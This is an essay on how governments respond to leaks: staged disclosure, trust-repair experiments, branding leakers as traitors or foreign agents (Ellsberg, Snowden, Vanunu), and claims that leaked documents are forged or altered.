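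When leaks are published in stages, a later document may expose a false or careless claim that a government made in answer to an earlier story. ProPublica collected six official claims about surveillance that disclosures had undermined by the summer of 2013. In July 2012, for example, Alexander had said that the NSA did not "hold data on U.S. citizens". After the leaks, he confirmed that it kept their telephone records for five years. In another case, the NSA published a fact sheet about its programmes three days after the first Guardian story. On 24 June two senators, Wyden and Mark Udall, wrote to Alexander that the fact sheet contained a significant inaccuracy. The agency removed it from its website the next day without saying what was wrong.

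An official who expects more documents to come out therefore has good reason to check the facts before denying anything, or to say nothing. But publishing leaks in stages means that readers see only what journalists have chosen to print so far, and an early story may lack a document that would make a programme look better or worse. Staged publication also gives the government time to prepare. Within weeks of the first stories, the Obama administration was declassifying details of the surveillance programmes to make its own case.

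### Denial and apology in experiments

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) tested whether an accused person does better to deny or to apologise. In two experiments, students played managers hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a recorded job interview. They learned of an accusation from the applicant's previous job, over a client's tax return that reported too little income. In some versions, the applicant was accused of not knowing the tax rules well enough, a failure of competence. In others, the accusation was of understating the income on purpose to please an important client, a failure of honesty. For each accusation, the applicant either apologised or denied responsibility.

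Apologising restored trust better than denying when the accusation concerned competence, but denying worked better when it concerned honesty. The researchers attribute this to how people interpret the two kinds of failure. A capable accountant can make a mistake and learn from it, so admitting one does limited harm and suggests that it won't happen again. But people tend to think that only a dishonest person cheats, so an apology for cheating confirms to them that the accountant is dishonest, while a denial leaves room for doubt.

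The second experiment also varied what the students learned after the applicant had replied. Applicants who had apologised kept more trust than those who had denied guilt when later evidence showed they were guilty, but less when it showed they were innocent. The advantage of denying dishonesty therefore depends on nobody proving the dishonesty, which a leaker with documents can do. The findings also imply that an official accused of dishonesty has more to gain from a false denial the better the secret is kept.

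Clapper's letter fits the pattern. He apologised for a lapse of memory, which is a failure of competence, and denied lying, which would be a failure of honesty. This doesn't show the apology was insincere, because someone who really had forgotten the programme would have written much the same thing.

*Silence Speaks Volumes* (2007), a later paper by the same researchers, compared refusing to comment with apologizing and denying, and found it a poor way to repair trust after an accusation of either dishonesty or incompetence. Like an apology, a refusal does nothing to dispel a charge of dishonesty, and like a denial, it offers no sign that an incompetent person will improve.

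These results apply only loosely to governments. The students were judging a stranger, shortly after hearing the accusation, and had no political loyalties to defend, whereas most voters already have an opinion of the president whose officials are speaking. An accountant also has no legal duty to conceal the truth about a tax return. Clapper had a legal duty to protect the telephone programme, and some people will forgive a false answer for that reason. The experiments also included no one like Wyden, who knew from the start that the answer was false but could not say so.

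## Calling the leaker a traitor or a foreign agent

Edward Snowden identified himself publicly on 9 June 2013, four days after the Guardian published the order to Verizon. By then American officials could hardly deny that the order was real, but they could attack the man who leaked it. Calling a leaker a traitor or a spy shifts the argument from what the person disclosed to who they are and why they did it. Journalists often contribute to this shift, because a fugitive's travels are easier to write about than a surveillance law.

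The accusation also discourages people from repeating the leak or supporting the leaker. A politician who quotes the documents may have to explain why they are relying on someone called a traitor, and civil servants who agree with the leaker have a reason to keep quiet. The American Constitution Society (2018) argued that the first Trump administration's measures against "leaks" were discouraging even legally protected disclosures.

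Beggan (2021), who studied Donald Trump's responses to whistleblowers, adds that the target of an allegation can accuse the whistleblower of belonging to a conspiracy, a charge that is very hard to disprove. A leaker may be able to prove that a document is genuine but would struggle to prove that no foreign spy gave them instructions.

A leaker's motive sometimes matters, because someone working for a hostile government might mix forgeries with genuine papers or leave out those that make a programme look reasonable. Readers have good reason to ask about the source when they have only the leaker's word, or when the selection could mislead them. But once someone independent has authenticated a document, the leaker's character has no bearing on whether it is real.

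### What "traitor" can mean

People who call a leaker a traitor may mean that the leaker broke the law, that the leak helped an adversary, or that the leaker was working for one. These claims need different evidence. Prosecutors can often prove lawbreaking from computer records and the leaker's admissions. To show that a leak helped an adversary, officials need evidence that the adversary learned something useful from it. To show that the leaker was a foreign agent, they need evidence of an agreement, such as instructions or payments. If they want to blame the foreign government for the leak, they should also show that the agreement came first.

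American law makes the first two claims easy to confuse with the last. Thoelecke (2026) explains in *The Public Interest Defense* that the Espionage Act, the main law used against leakers, barely distinguishes a spy from a whistleblower because it treats motive as irrelevant. Snowden could not argue in court that his disclosures had benefited the public. A conviction under the Act would therefore not show that he had served a foreign power. The Constitution limits treason, a separate crime, to waging war against the United States or helping its enemies. Prosecutors charged Snowden in June 2013 with theft of government property and two offences under the Espionage Act, but not with treason.

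Someone can accept one of the claims and reject the others. Eric Holder was attorney general when the Justice Department charged Snowden. In 2016, after leaving office, Holder said that Snowden had acted illegally and should face a penalty, but had performed a public service by starting a debate.

None of the three claims would make a leaked document false. Israel convicted Mordechai Vanunu of treason for describing its nuclear programme to a British newspaper, and the conviction made his account more believable.

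### Daniel Ellsberg and the burglars

Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst, copied a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, and the New York Times began publishing it in June 1971. The government asked the courts to stop newspapers from printing these "Pentagon Papers", and lost. It did not claim that the papers were forgeries. Prosecutors charged Ellsberg and Anthony Russo, who had helped him copy the papers, with conspiracy, theft and espionage offences.

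President Richard Nixon feared that Ellsberg would leak more and wanted to discredit him publicly, according to the Library of Congress' *Drawing Justice*. The White House set up a unit whose members were called the "plumbers" because their job was to stop leaks. In September 1971 the unit organised a burglary at the Los Angeles office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, Lewis Fielding, to look for damaging material. The Library of Congress attributes the order to Nixon, who denied knowing about the burglary beforehand. His adviser John Ehrlichman, who had approved a covert attempt to examine Fielding's files, later went to prison for his part in the burglary.

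The burglars found nothing useful. Howard Hunt, one of the organisers, testified that they also considered searching Fielding's home but decided it was too risky. According to Time's *Nixon's Nightmare*, when Hunt tried to tell Charles Colson, another of Nixon's advisers, about the failed search, Colson said, "I don't want to hear anything about it". The unit later collected FBI records on Ellsberg's personality to help the CIA write a secondhand psychiatric profile of him.

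Ellsberg's trial was well advanced when the government began disclosing all this to the judge, Matthew Byrne, on 26 April 1973. Byrne revealed that he had met Ehrlichman earlier that month and discussed becoming director of the FBI. It then emerged that the FBI had overheard Ellsberg while tapping the home telephone of Morton Halperin, a White House consultant. A year earlier, Byrne had demanded an account of any such eavesdropping. Time's *Pentagon Papers* reported that the tapes and logs had since disappeared from the files of the FBI and the Justice Department.

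On 11 May Byrne offered the defence a choice between asking him to dismiss the case and letting the jury reach a verdict. The lawyers chose dismissal after about a minute. In the ruling, which Famous Trials reproduces, Byrne said that the "bizarre events have incurably infected the prosecution". He considered declaring only a mistrial but thought this would be unfair, because the government could then have tried both men again before a different jury.

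No jury ever decided whether Ellsberg had broken the law, although Byrne said he would have preferred to see the charges fully tried. By trying to ruin Ellsberg's reputation, the White House lost its chance to prove the accusation it had the best evidence for. Colson pleaded guilty in 1974 to obstructing justice through a scheme to defame Ellsberg while he was awaiting trial. However, the case illustrates the danger of burglary and wiretapping more than the danger of name-calling, because Byrne would probably have had no reason to stop the trial if Nixon's staff had only called Ellsberg a traitor in speeches.

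### The first accusations against Snowden

The day after Snowden named himself, Senator Dianne Feinstein, chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that she did not regard him as a whistleblower and that he had committed an act of treason. House Speaker John Boehner called him a traitor on 11 June. Other critics called him a "hacker", "high-school dropout" or "narcissist", labels that The New York Review of Books' *Whistleblower, Leaker, Traitor, Spy* collected that summer.

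On 16 June Dick Cheney, a former vice president, also called Snowden a traitor and said he was suspicious because Snowden had gone to China. Snowden was in Hong Kong, a Chinese territory that then had its own courts and a fairly free press. He replied in an online interview the next day that a Chinese spy would have flown directly to Beijing.

Suspicion moved to Russia after Snowden arrived there. In January 2014 Mike Rogers, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said on television that it was no coincidence that Snowden had ended up with the Russian security service. He also thought Snowden lacked the technical ability to do some of what he had done. A senior FBI official told the New York Times that the bureau still believed Snowden had acted alone, and Snowden told the New Yorker that he had.

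The committee's own review later weakened Rogers's argument about technical ability, because it described how Snowden got the files by methods that did not require a foreign government's help. He had worked as a systems administrator, which gave him wide access to the NSA's networks, and according to the committee he abused that access and tricked colleagues into giving him their credentials.

### The House committee's report

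Rogers and the House Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat ordered the review in August 2014. The committee unanimously approved the resulting *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), but that September it published only a short summary, on the eve of the premiere of a sympathetic film about Snowden. It released a longer, heavily redacted version in December. Committee members also wrote to President Obama urging him not to pardon Snowden, who they said was "not a patriot" and "not a whistleblower" but "a criminal", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Snowden Aftermath* (2016).

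The committee did not want to disturb a future prosecution, so it did not interview Snowden, his NSA colleagues and supervisors, or anyone the Justice Department might call as a witness at his trial. Its staff spoke to officials who had read reports of other people's interviews with the colleagues and supervisors, so much of the committee's account of Snowden's character was third-hand.

The summary called Snowden "a serial exaggerator and fabricator" and gave examples. Barton Gellman, who had received NSA documents from Snowden and reported on them for the Washington Post, answered the examples one by one in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. He disclosed his own stake, including a book he was writing. He counted six claims and judged four false, one hard to believe and one true.

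The committee said Snowden never obtained the equivalent of a high-school diploma. Gellman had seen the official test report, which showed that Snowden scored 3550 in May 2004, when he needed 2250 to pass, and received his diploma the next month. The committee also said Snowden claimed to have left army training with broken legs when he really had shin splints. Gellman replied that the army's paperwork recorded stress fractures in both legs. The committee was right that Snowden told his supervisor he needed time off for epilepsy treatment when he was about to fly to Hong Kong.

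In footnotes to the longer version, the committee partly answered these points. It wrote that untreated shin splints can develop into stress fractures, but that it had found no evidence of a training accident. It also noted that Snowden had written online in 2006 that he had no high-school diploma, and had stated on a 2012 résumé that he graduated from "Maryland High School" in 2001. Gellman is clearly right that the diploma exists, though the committee was still right that Snowden had given inconsistent accounts of his education.

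But these disputes had nothing to do with whether the NSA had collected Americans' telephone records. Congress had already ended that collection, and its decision did not depend on whether Snowden's résumé was accurate. Gellman complained that the summary did not discuss reforming surveillance. It considered only measures to prevent another leak.

The committee had a stronger argument about how Snowden disclosed the documents. He has said he raised concerns with more than ten officials, but the committee found no evidence of this. In his one email to the NSA's lawyers, he asked whether executive orders rank equally with laws passed by Congress. The committee also dated his mass downloading to July 2012, eight months before the Clapper testimony that he called a breaking point. It argued that he could have gone safely to Congress under a 1998 law on intelligence whistleblowers. But it conceded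 that the law did not explicitly forbid reprisals, and it relied on a Defense Department regulation for that protection. Gellman wrote that the Washington Post had examined the claim that whistleblower laws would have protected Snowden and found it largely incorrect.

### Whether the leak helped adversaries

Foreign spies and terrorists can read newspapers too, so America's adversaries must have learned something from the disclosures. The committee said the disclosures had caused the United States to lose sources of intelligence that had saved American lives, but the details remain secret. Gellman accepts that the leak did some damage but thinks it did much more good.

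The size of the damage depends partly on how many documents Snowden took. The committee put the number at 1.5 million. By August 2016, newspapers had published or mentioned less than a tenth of one percent of them. Gellman notes that senior intelligence officials had described such totals as guesses. Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said "we assume that he took" everything he could reach. Techdirt's *House Intel Committee Says Snowden's Not A Whistleblower* (2016) argues that moving documents was part of Snowden's job, so the records of what he moved do not show what he took away.

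The committee had better support for its claim that most of the documents had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. A Defense Department review listed thirteen high-risk issues, and the committee warned that eight of them would put troops at greater risk in a future war if the Russian or Chinese government had the information. This danger is serious but conditional. Snowden has said that he gave all his documents to journalists in Hong Kong and took none to Russia.

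Deciding what counts as damage is also difficult. Gellman and a colleague revealed that the NSA was tapping the links between the data centres of large internet companies, and Google, Microsoft and Yahoo then encrypted those links. The agency probably lost a source of information, but millions of people's messages became safer from other spies.

### Whether Snowden worked for Russia

On 23 June 2013 Snowden flew from Hong Kong to Moscow with Sarah Harrison of WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes leaked documents. He did not board a flight to Havana the next day. According to Gellman, Snowden was trying to reach Ecuador, and the American government trapped him in the airport by revoking his passport. American officials said they had revoked it before he left Hong Kong, but the authorities there let him leave anyway. He stayed at the airport until 1 August, when Russia gave him asylum.

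Snowden's plan to travel on to Latin America counts against the idea that Moscow was always his destination. However, Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, said in September 2013 that Snowden had met Russian diplomats in Hong Kong. If so, Russia knew about him before he landed, but someone seeking a country's protection might well speak to its diplomats without being its agent.

The House Intelligence Committee devoted a separate part of its review to foreign influence, but nearly all of it is blacked out. In one visible sentence, which it included in its list of highlights, the committee wrote that since arriving in Moscow Snowden "has had, and continues to have, contact with Russian intelligence services". Sullivan and Lardner of the Associated Press observed that the government redacted the next sentence. "Contact" could mean anything from regular briefings to an unwanted visit. Snowden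 wrote in his 2019 memoir that Russian officers tried to recruit him at the airport and that he refused.

The committee also cited the deputy chairman of a Russian parliamentary defence committee, who told an American radio reporter in 2016 that "Snowden did share intelligence". He added that this was what security services do, which sounds more like an assumption than inside knowledge. A Russian politician also has his own reasons for wanting people to think that a famous American helped Moscow.

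Other parts of the review are more cautious. A footnote quotes Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, telling the committee in June 2013 that it was "not clear" whether there was such a connection, although he found Snowden's behaviour odd. The committee also revealed that the intelligence agencies' damage assessment, unlike those for earlier leaks, did not examine whether the leaker was a foreign agent. The redacted pages may contain evidence of recruitment, but the committee was plainly eager to discredit Snowden, and its public summary never alleges that Russia or China recruited him. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reports that when the longer version came out, Snowden said it was full of "obvious falsehoods".

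Russia made Snowden a permanent resident in 2020, and Putin granted him citizenship in September 2022, seven months after the full invasion of Ukraine. Snowden said that he and his wife did not want to be separated from their sons. The decree shows that he depends on the Russian government's goodwill, which gives him a reason to be careful about what he says in public. His critics took it as confirmation of what they had always said, but it is poor evidence about whom he was working for in 2013, when he had few other places to go.

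Snowden disclosed classified documents without permission, and adversaries could read what newspapers printed. He has lived under Russian protection since 2013. Russian intelligence officers have probably tried to get information from him and may have succeeded. Nobody has produced public evidence that Russia or China recruited him before the leak or directed it.

### Accusations in 2025

More than a decade later, American senators still treated the word "traitor" as a test of loyalty. At Tulsi Gabbard's confirmation hearing for director of national intelligence in January 2025, members of both parties pressed her to call Snowden a traitor. She refused, repeatedly answering that he had broken the law and adding that he had exposed illegal programmes. The Senate narrowly confirmed her.

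In April 2025 President Trump ordered an investigation of Miles Taylor, a former homeland security official who had anonymously written a newspaper article and a book criticising him during his first term. The presidential memorandum suggested that Taylor's conduct was treasonous and might have violated the Espionage Act. Its title called him an "Egregious Leaker" and a "Disseminator of Falsehoods". The two labels fit together awkwardly, since a made-up claim doesn't reveal a secret, though someone could leak some facts and invent others. Treason is an especially poor description of Taylor's conduct because he had mostly described how officials regarded the president. Two months later Steve Witkoff called the leak about Iran's nuclear sites treasonous too, but that leak concerned a classified military assessment.

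### Whether the public accepted the label

Quinnipiac University's *U.S. Voters Say Snowden Is Whistle-Blower, Not Traitor* (2013) reports a national poll in which 55 percent of registered voters called Snowden more of a whistleblower and 34 percent more of a traitor. The pollsters noted that this went against the nearly unanimous view of the political establishment. Their question offered only those two labels and mentioned only the telephone programme, and they conducted the poll before Russia granted Snowden asylum.

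Many people also seem to have distinguished lawbreaking from treason. Pew Research Center's *Public Split Over Impact of NSA Leak, But Most Want Snowden Prosecuted* (2013) found that a majority of Americans thought the government should prosecute Snowden. These surveys show that the accusation of treason failed to persuade most voters that summer. It would take an experiment to show how many more people would have supported Snowden if nobody had called him a traitor.

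### The same article from Oppenheimer and from Pravda

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) describes an experiment on what happens when people distrust a source. The researchers gave Yale history students four short articles, on antihistamine drugs, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Each article had one version for and one against the proposition it discussed. The researchers varied the author or publication named at the end, so that some students saw a trusted name and others saw a distrusted one on the same text.

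For the article on whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine, the trusted source was Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The distrusted source was Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. About 94 percent of the students rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with about 1 percent for Pravda.

The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later, and did not know the last test was coming. The main analysis used the 61 students who attended all three sessions, each of whom had read four articles. Hovland and Weiss measured the net change, which is the percentage of cases in which a student moved towards the article's position minus the percentage in which a student moved away. The table adds the later shifts they reported to the immediate change.

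| Source named on the article | Net change immediately | Net change after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| All trusted sources | 23% | 12% |
| All distrusted sources | 7% | 14% |
| Oppenheimer, on submarines | 36% | 20% |
| Pravda, on submarines | 0% | 14% |

At first, a distrusted name removed most of the articles' persuasive effect. Four weeks later, the difference between trusted and distrusted sources had disappeared overall, because students had moved away from the positions of sources they trusted and closer to those of sources they distrusted. Psychologists call the delayed gain for distrusted sources the sleeper effect. Students also learned nearly as much from sources they distrusted. Immediately after reading, they answered 84 percent of factual questions correctly when they trusted the source and 81.5 percent when they didn't, and the scores were still close a month later.

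Hovland and Weiss concluded that the students learned the content regardless of the source, but at first resisted accepting it if they distrusted the source. After a few weeks, they could think of the subject without always thinking of the source, so their resistance faded faster than their memory of the content. If leaks work the same way, attacking a leaker will help the government most in the first days, when legislators are deciding whether to investigate.

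However, the researchers expected no such recovery when people automatically think of the source when they think of the issue. This applies to Snowden, whose name became the usual label for the whole affair. A government can also maintain the association by repeating the accusation. The House committee's letter and summary, which came three years after the first story, would have reminded many people of the accusations against him.

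The students in the experiment were a small and unusual group who had to read the articles in class, and only 25 read the submarine article under Oppenheimer's name and 36 under Pravda's. The experiment had no neutral source for comparison, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from distrust of Pravda and how much from admiration for Oppenheimer. More importantly, Pravda was supposed to have written the article, whereas Snowden did not write the order to Verizon that he leaked. Even someone who thinks he is a liar still has to explain the court order, which the government has admitted is genuine.

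### Newer experiments

Recent studies suggest that attacks on a source can work, but less reliably than the 1951 result might imply. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. Those who had first read a short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their own party found it less persuasive than those who had read a neutral message. The chatbot could offer only arguments, though, which are weaker than a leaker's documents.

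*When Do Sources Persuade* reports an experiment with three rounds of surveys, in which researchers raised or lowered the credibility of an invented source. This changed people's opinion of the source for some time. It made some difference to how persuasive the source's articles were on more partisan issues, but none on a less partisan one. A government may therefore make a leaker unpopular without stopping people from believing the leak.

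People also have to notice a warning before it can affect them. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* reports a 2022 experiment on the labels Twitter attached to foreign governments' media accounts. The labels did not reduce Americans' belief in false claims, apparently because few people noticed them. Labels saying that fact-checkers had disputed the claims did reduce belief. People are much more likely to notice an accusation of treason on the evening news than a small tag, but the result fits the idea that evidence against a claim reduces belief in it more than a warning about who made it.

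None of these experiments involved a real leaker. One on leaked emails, *Hacking the discourse*, found that people considered them more credible than other political information from anonymous sources. Its author warns that leaks can also spread disinformation, which gives officials a fair reason to ask who is behind one. In research on workplace whistleblowing, people usually thought better of someone who reported a colleague for stealing, but much less so if the whistleblower already disliked the colleague, according to Kellogg Insight (2024). This may be why the House committee spent so many pages on Snowden's quarrels with his managers.

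*National Security Whistleblowing* (Joseph, 2018), a plan for a survey experiment, argues that harsh punishment for all whistleblowers can encourage honesty. Outsiders usually cannot check claims about secret programmes, so they cannot reward honest whistleblowers and punish dishonest ones. But if all of them face harsh punishment, people with nothing important to reveal are less likely to take the risk. On this view, a leaker who accepts prison or exile becomes more believable, so being called a traitor or a foreign agent could work to the leaker's advantage. However, the same punishment will also silence honest employees who can't take the risk, and an agent whom a foreign government has promised to protect has much less to fear from it.

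## Claiming that leaked documents are fake

A government can dispute leaked documents instead of attacking the leaker. Officials who call a document fake may mean that someone invented the whole document or altered a real one. They also hint that a document is fake when they can truthfully say only that nobody has established where it came from. Each claim needs different evidence, and officials often don't specify which one they are making.

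### Forged, altered or of unknown origin

In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published secret Chinese papers it called the China Cables. They included a 2017 manual for the camps in Xinjiang where China was holding large numbers of Uighurs and other Muslims. The manual told staff to prevent escapes, double-lock the doors and leave no blind spots in the video surveillance. China's embassy in London called the papers "pure fabrication and fake news" and said the centres provided vocational training to prevent terrorism.

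The embassy did not identify any mistakes in the papers. James Mulvenon, a specialist in Chinese government documents, told the consortium that their format matched other classified Chinese papers he had seen, and former detainees had described similar conditions. The Associated Press later reported, citing people in touch with government employees in Xinjiang, that officials there were destroying documents and tightening control over information. They would have had little reason to do this if the papers were forgeries. Eight days before the China Cables appeared, the New York Times had published about 400 pages of other internal papers about the camps. The foreign ministry accused the newspaper of smearing China but did not dispute that those papers were real.

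Some leaks really are altered, and these are harder to recognise than complete forgeries because most of the text is genuine. In October 2016 hackers tricked David Satter, an American journalist critical of the Kremlin, into giving them his email password. A pro-Russian group called CyberBerkut then published one of his documents, a report on a Russian-language journalism project at the American-funded broadcaster Radio Liberty. In 2017 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, compared the published version with Satter's original and found that someone had removed references to Radio Liberty and added unrelated articles, including some from the website of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The changes made it look as though Satter was paying for a wide campaign against the Russian government, and Russian state media reported it that way.

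Citizen Lab could identify the changes because Satter still had the original. A government usually has the original of its own document too, but publishing it, or saying which page is false, would confirm the rest of the leak. Even an honest official therefore has a reason to say only that "some" of the material is false, as a dishonest one would.

In April 2023, classified Pentagon briefings spread across the internet after Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted them on Discord. One page circulated in two versions. The earlier version estimated that 35,500 to 43,000 Russian soldiers and 16,000 to 17,500 Ukrainian soldiers had died in the war. A later version, which circulated on pro-Russian channels, lowered Russian deaths to between 16,000 and 17,500 and raised Ukrainian deaths to between 61,000 and 71,500. The Pentagon was therefore right to say that some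 of the images appeared altered.

Allied governments made broader claims. One of the papers described two senior South Korean officials worrying that artillery shells they might sell to the United States would end up in Ukraine. The South Korean president's office said that the two countries' defence ministers agreed that a considerable number of the documents were fabrications, but it did not identify a false passage in the paper about its own officials. Another page listed 50 British and 15 French special forces soldiers in Ukraine. Britain's Ministry of Defence said that the leak had shown "a serious level of inaccuracy", which could be true of a perfectly genuine document, because American analysts make mistakes. The French armed forces minister's office said that no French forces were "engaged in operations" in Ukraine and that it did not comment on documents of uncertain origin. (The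 wording left room for soldiers doing something else there, such as guarding an embassy.)

In March 2024 Teixeira pleaded guilty to illegally keeping and sharing national defence information, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. His plea makes it very hard to argue that the whole leak was forged. It doesn't show that every statement in the documents was correct, or that nobody tampered with copies after he posted them.

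### When the doubters were right

People who call a leak fake are sometimes right. On 8 September 2004, two months before a presidential election, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard during the Vietnam War. It showed memos supposedly written in 1972 and 1973 by Bush's commander, Jerry Killian, who died in 1984. The memos suggested that Bush had disobeyed an order to take a medical examination and that Killian was under pressure to give him a favourable evaluation.

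Within hours, people on conservative websites pointed out that the memos looked as if they had been typed on a modern word processor. One blogger retyped a memo in Microsoft Word with the default settings and got a nearly perfect match. CBS had only photocopies, so nobody could test the age of the original ink or paper. Its source, the former Guard officer Bill Burkett, then changed his account of who had given him the memos. On 20 September CBS said that it could not prove they were authentic and should not have used them. An outside panel severely criticised the network's checks but did not conclude that the memos were forgeries. CBS dismissed the report's producer, and three other staff members had to leave.

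Before the broadcast, CBS showed the memos to Dan Bartlett, a White House adviser, who did not dispute them. CBS staff treated this as a sign that the memos were real. But Bartlett had no way of knowing what a dead officer had kept in his private files, so his failure to dispute the memos was very weak evidence that they were real.

Much of the story didn't depend on the memos. Official records showed that Bush had lost his permission to fly in 1972 after missing his medical examination. On the day of the CBS broadcast, the Boston Globe reported, also from official records, that he had not met his service commitments. Marian Carr Knox, who had been Killian's secretary, said that she had not typed the memos and thought they were fake, but that they reflected what Killian had believed. After the memos lost credibility, however, the press mostly discussed CBS. The Bush campaign did not have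 to rebut the Globe's findings in detail, because the public associated the whole subject with a discredited broadcast. A discredited document can therefore draw attention away from sound evidence against an official, no matter who made the document or why.

### Mordechai Vanunu's photographs

Journalists can avoid a failure like CBS's, but doing so takes time, during which a source may be in danger. Mordechai Vanunu worked for nearly ten years as a technician at Israel's nuclear research centre near Dimona. Israel did not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. It had once passed the site off as a textile factory, according to researchers at Middlebury, an American college, who studied declassified papers about it. Before leaving his job in 1985, Vanunu smuggled in a camera and took about 60 photographs, many in an underground plant. In September 1986 he brought his story to the Sunday Times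 in London.

The newspaper had embarrassed itself three years earlier by publishing forged diaries that it believed were Adolf Hitler's. Its staff now wondered whether Vanunu was another hoaxer, or perhaps an Israeli agent planting a false story, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bombs Beneath the Sand*. One reporter went to Israel and found people who recognised Vanunu from a photograph and confirmed where he had worked. Others questioned him for about four weeks and invited Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, to interview him and look for scientific errors.

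Barnaby found the details accurate. Hounam reported in *Revealed* (1986) that Barnaby was particularly struck that the flow rates Vanunu quoted for the plant matched the quantities of plutonium it was supposed to produce. Theodore Taylor, who had designed American nuclear weapons, studied the photographs and a transcript of Vanunu's evidence and concluded that there should no longer be any doubt that Israel was a nuclear weapons state. Other scientists in Britain's nuclear industry agreed but asked to remain anonymous. The experts estimated that Israel had built between 100 and 200 weapons, based on a production rate of about 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for ten bombs. Earlier estimates of the number of weapons had been about a tenth as high.

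These checks gave strong reasons to think that Vanunu had worked in a plant that made plutonium for weapons. They established less about the number of bombs, which was an inference from what the plant could produce. The newspaper also wrote that Israel had "almost certainly" begun making thermonuclear weapons, but Vanunu had worked on materials, not finished bombs, and gave no specific evidence that Israel was building the most powerful type.

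Israel would not comment on the evidence but confirmed that Vanunu had worked at Dimona. Its embassy in London dismissed him as a minor technician who knew little about the reactor.

### The "conman" story

Another newspaper, the Sunday Mirror, was the first to suggest publicly that Vanunu was a fraud. Oscar Guerrero, a Colombian journalist who had been acting as Vanunu's agent, had also taken the story to the Mirror, a tabloid owned by the businessman Robert Maxwell. On 28 September 1986 the paper published Vanunu's photograph and called him a probable conman. The Sunday Times' *Mirrorgate* (1991) describes the article as a "spoiler", meant to weaken a rival's exclusive.

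Two days later Vanunu flew to Rome with a woman who had introduced herself as an American tourist named Cindy. She worked for Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Other agents drugged him and put him on a ship to Israel.

The Sunday Times knew only that its main witness, Mordechai Vanunu, had disappeared. Hounam, in *Mordechai Vanunu*, recalls that several senior colleagues wanted to delay the story or drop it. Peter Jenkins, a political columnist, thought it was probably a hoax, and the managing editor muttered that it would be the editor's version of the forged Hitler diaries. Hounam argued that the disappearance made the story more credible because someone had probably kidnapped Vanunu. The editor, Andrew Neil, published it on 5 October.

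Five years later the American reporter Seymour Hersh published *The Samson Option*, a book about Israel's nuclear weapons. It drew on Ari Ben-Menashe, who said he had been an Israeli intelligence agent. Ben-Menashe claimed that Nicholas Davies, foreign editor of the Sunday Mirror's sister paper, worked for Mossad and had followed instructions to arrange the conman story as disinformation. Davies and Maxwell denied the allegations, and Hersh received libel writs when he arrived in London.

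Hounam interviewed Ben-Menashe and thought he had invented most of his story. Ben-Menashe had boasted that the photograph in the Sunday Mirror came specially from Israel, but Hounam had taken it himself and given it to Guerrero. Ben-Menashe had also badly failed a lie-detector test given by ABC, an American television network. Hersh replied, reasonably, that such tests are unreliable. He conceded that his source did not always tell the whole truth but stood by the book. Davies damaged his own credibility by denying that he had ever been to Ohio, where he had allegedly discussed an arms deal, and then admitting that he had.

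In 1994 Maxwell's former company apologised to Hersh and his publisher for its newspapers' attacks on them and paid substantial damages, according to Deseret News' *writer wins damages apology in libel suit*. The settlement concerned how the newspapers had treated Hersh, and no court ruled on whether Davies or Maxwell had worked for Israel, though some people treat the settlement as proof of the Mossad story.

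Hounam's point about the photograph is damaging because he had first-hand knowledge of it, although he was also defending his newspaper's most famous story. Nobody has proved that Israel ordered the Sunday Mirror article. Commercial rivalry explains it well enough, and the article would have been useful to Israel either way.

### A secret trial and four decades of silence

Israel undermined the theory that Vanunu was a conman by going to such trouble to capture him. *40 years later* (Hall, 2026) recounts that Israel first denied to the British authorities that it was holding him, then confirmed it about a month after the Sunday Times published his story. Vanunu wrote on his palm that he had been "hijacked" in Rome and pressed it against the window of the van taking him to court so that reporters could read it. *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reported that in December 1986 Israel's military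 censor asked police to investigate a journalist alleged to be the source of a report about the kidnapping.

The trial took place behind closed doors. Guards made Vanunu wear a motorcycle helmet to hide his face, and once sounded sirens to drown out his voice. In March 1988 the judges convicted him of treason and espionage and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

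None of this led Israel to acknowledge its weapons. In December 2006 the prime minister, Ehud Olmert, seemed to include Israel in a list of nuclear powers during a television interview, but his aides quickly insisted that he had not meant to. Since Vanunu's release in 2004, Israel has not allowed him to leave the country or to speak to foreigners without permission. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected his appeal against the restrictions because it thought he would almost certainly publish what he knew. Hall points out that his information was by then more than 30 years old.

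Defenders of Israel's silence say it deters enemies without forcing neighbouring governments to respond with weapons of their own. Critics think its main purpose is to avoid embarrassment and to keep American aid, which US law restricts for some countries that acquire nuclear weapons. Both explanations help show why Israel didn't need to prove that Vanunu's photographs were fake and could let the world believe him, as long as no official agreed with him.

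### How to authenticate a document

Journalists and investigators combine several kinds of check, because each one can fail.

People checking whether a leaked document is real usually begin with the chain of custody, the record of everyone who has held it since it left its owner. Vanunu's photographs had a short chain, since he took them himself and handed them to reporters. The chain for the Killian memos was very poor. With a digital file, a careful reporter also computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one letter of the file. If a later copy produces the same hash, it matches the file the reporter received. But the hash can't show what happened to the file before then, and the first person in the chain may have forged it. A newspaper also can't publish the full chain without exposing its source.

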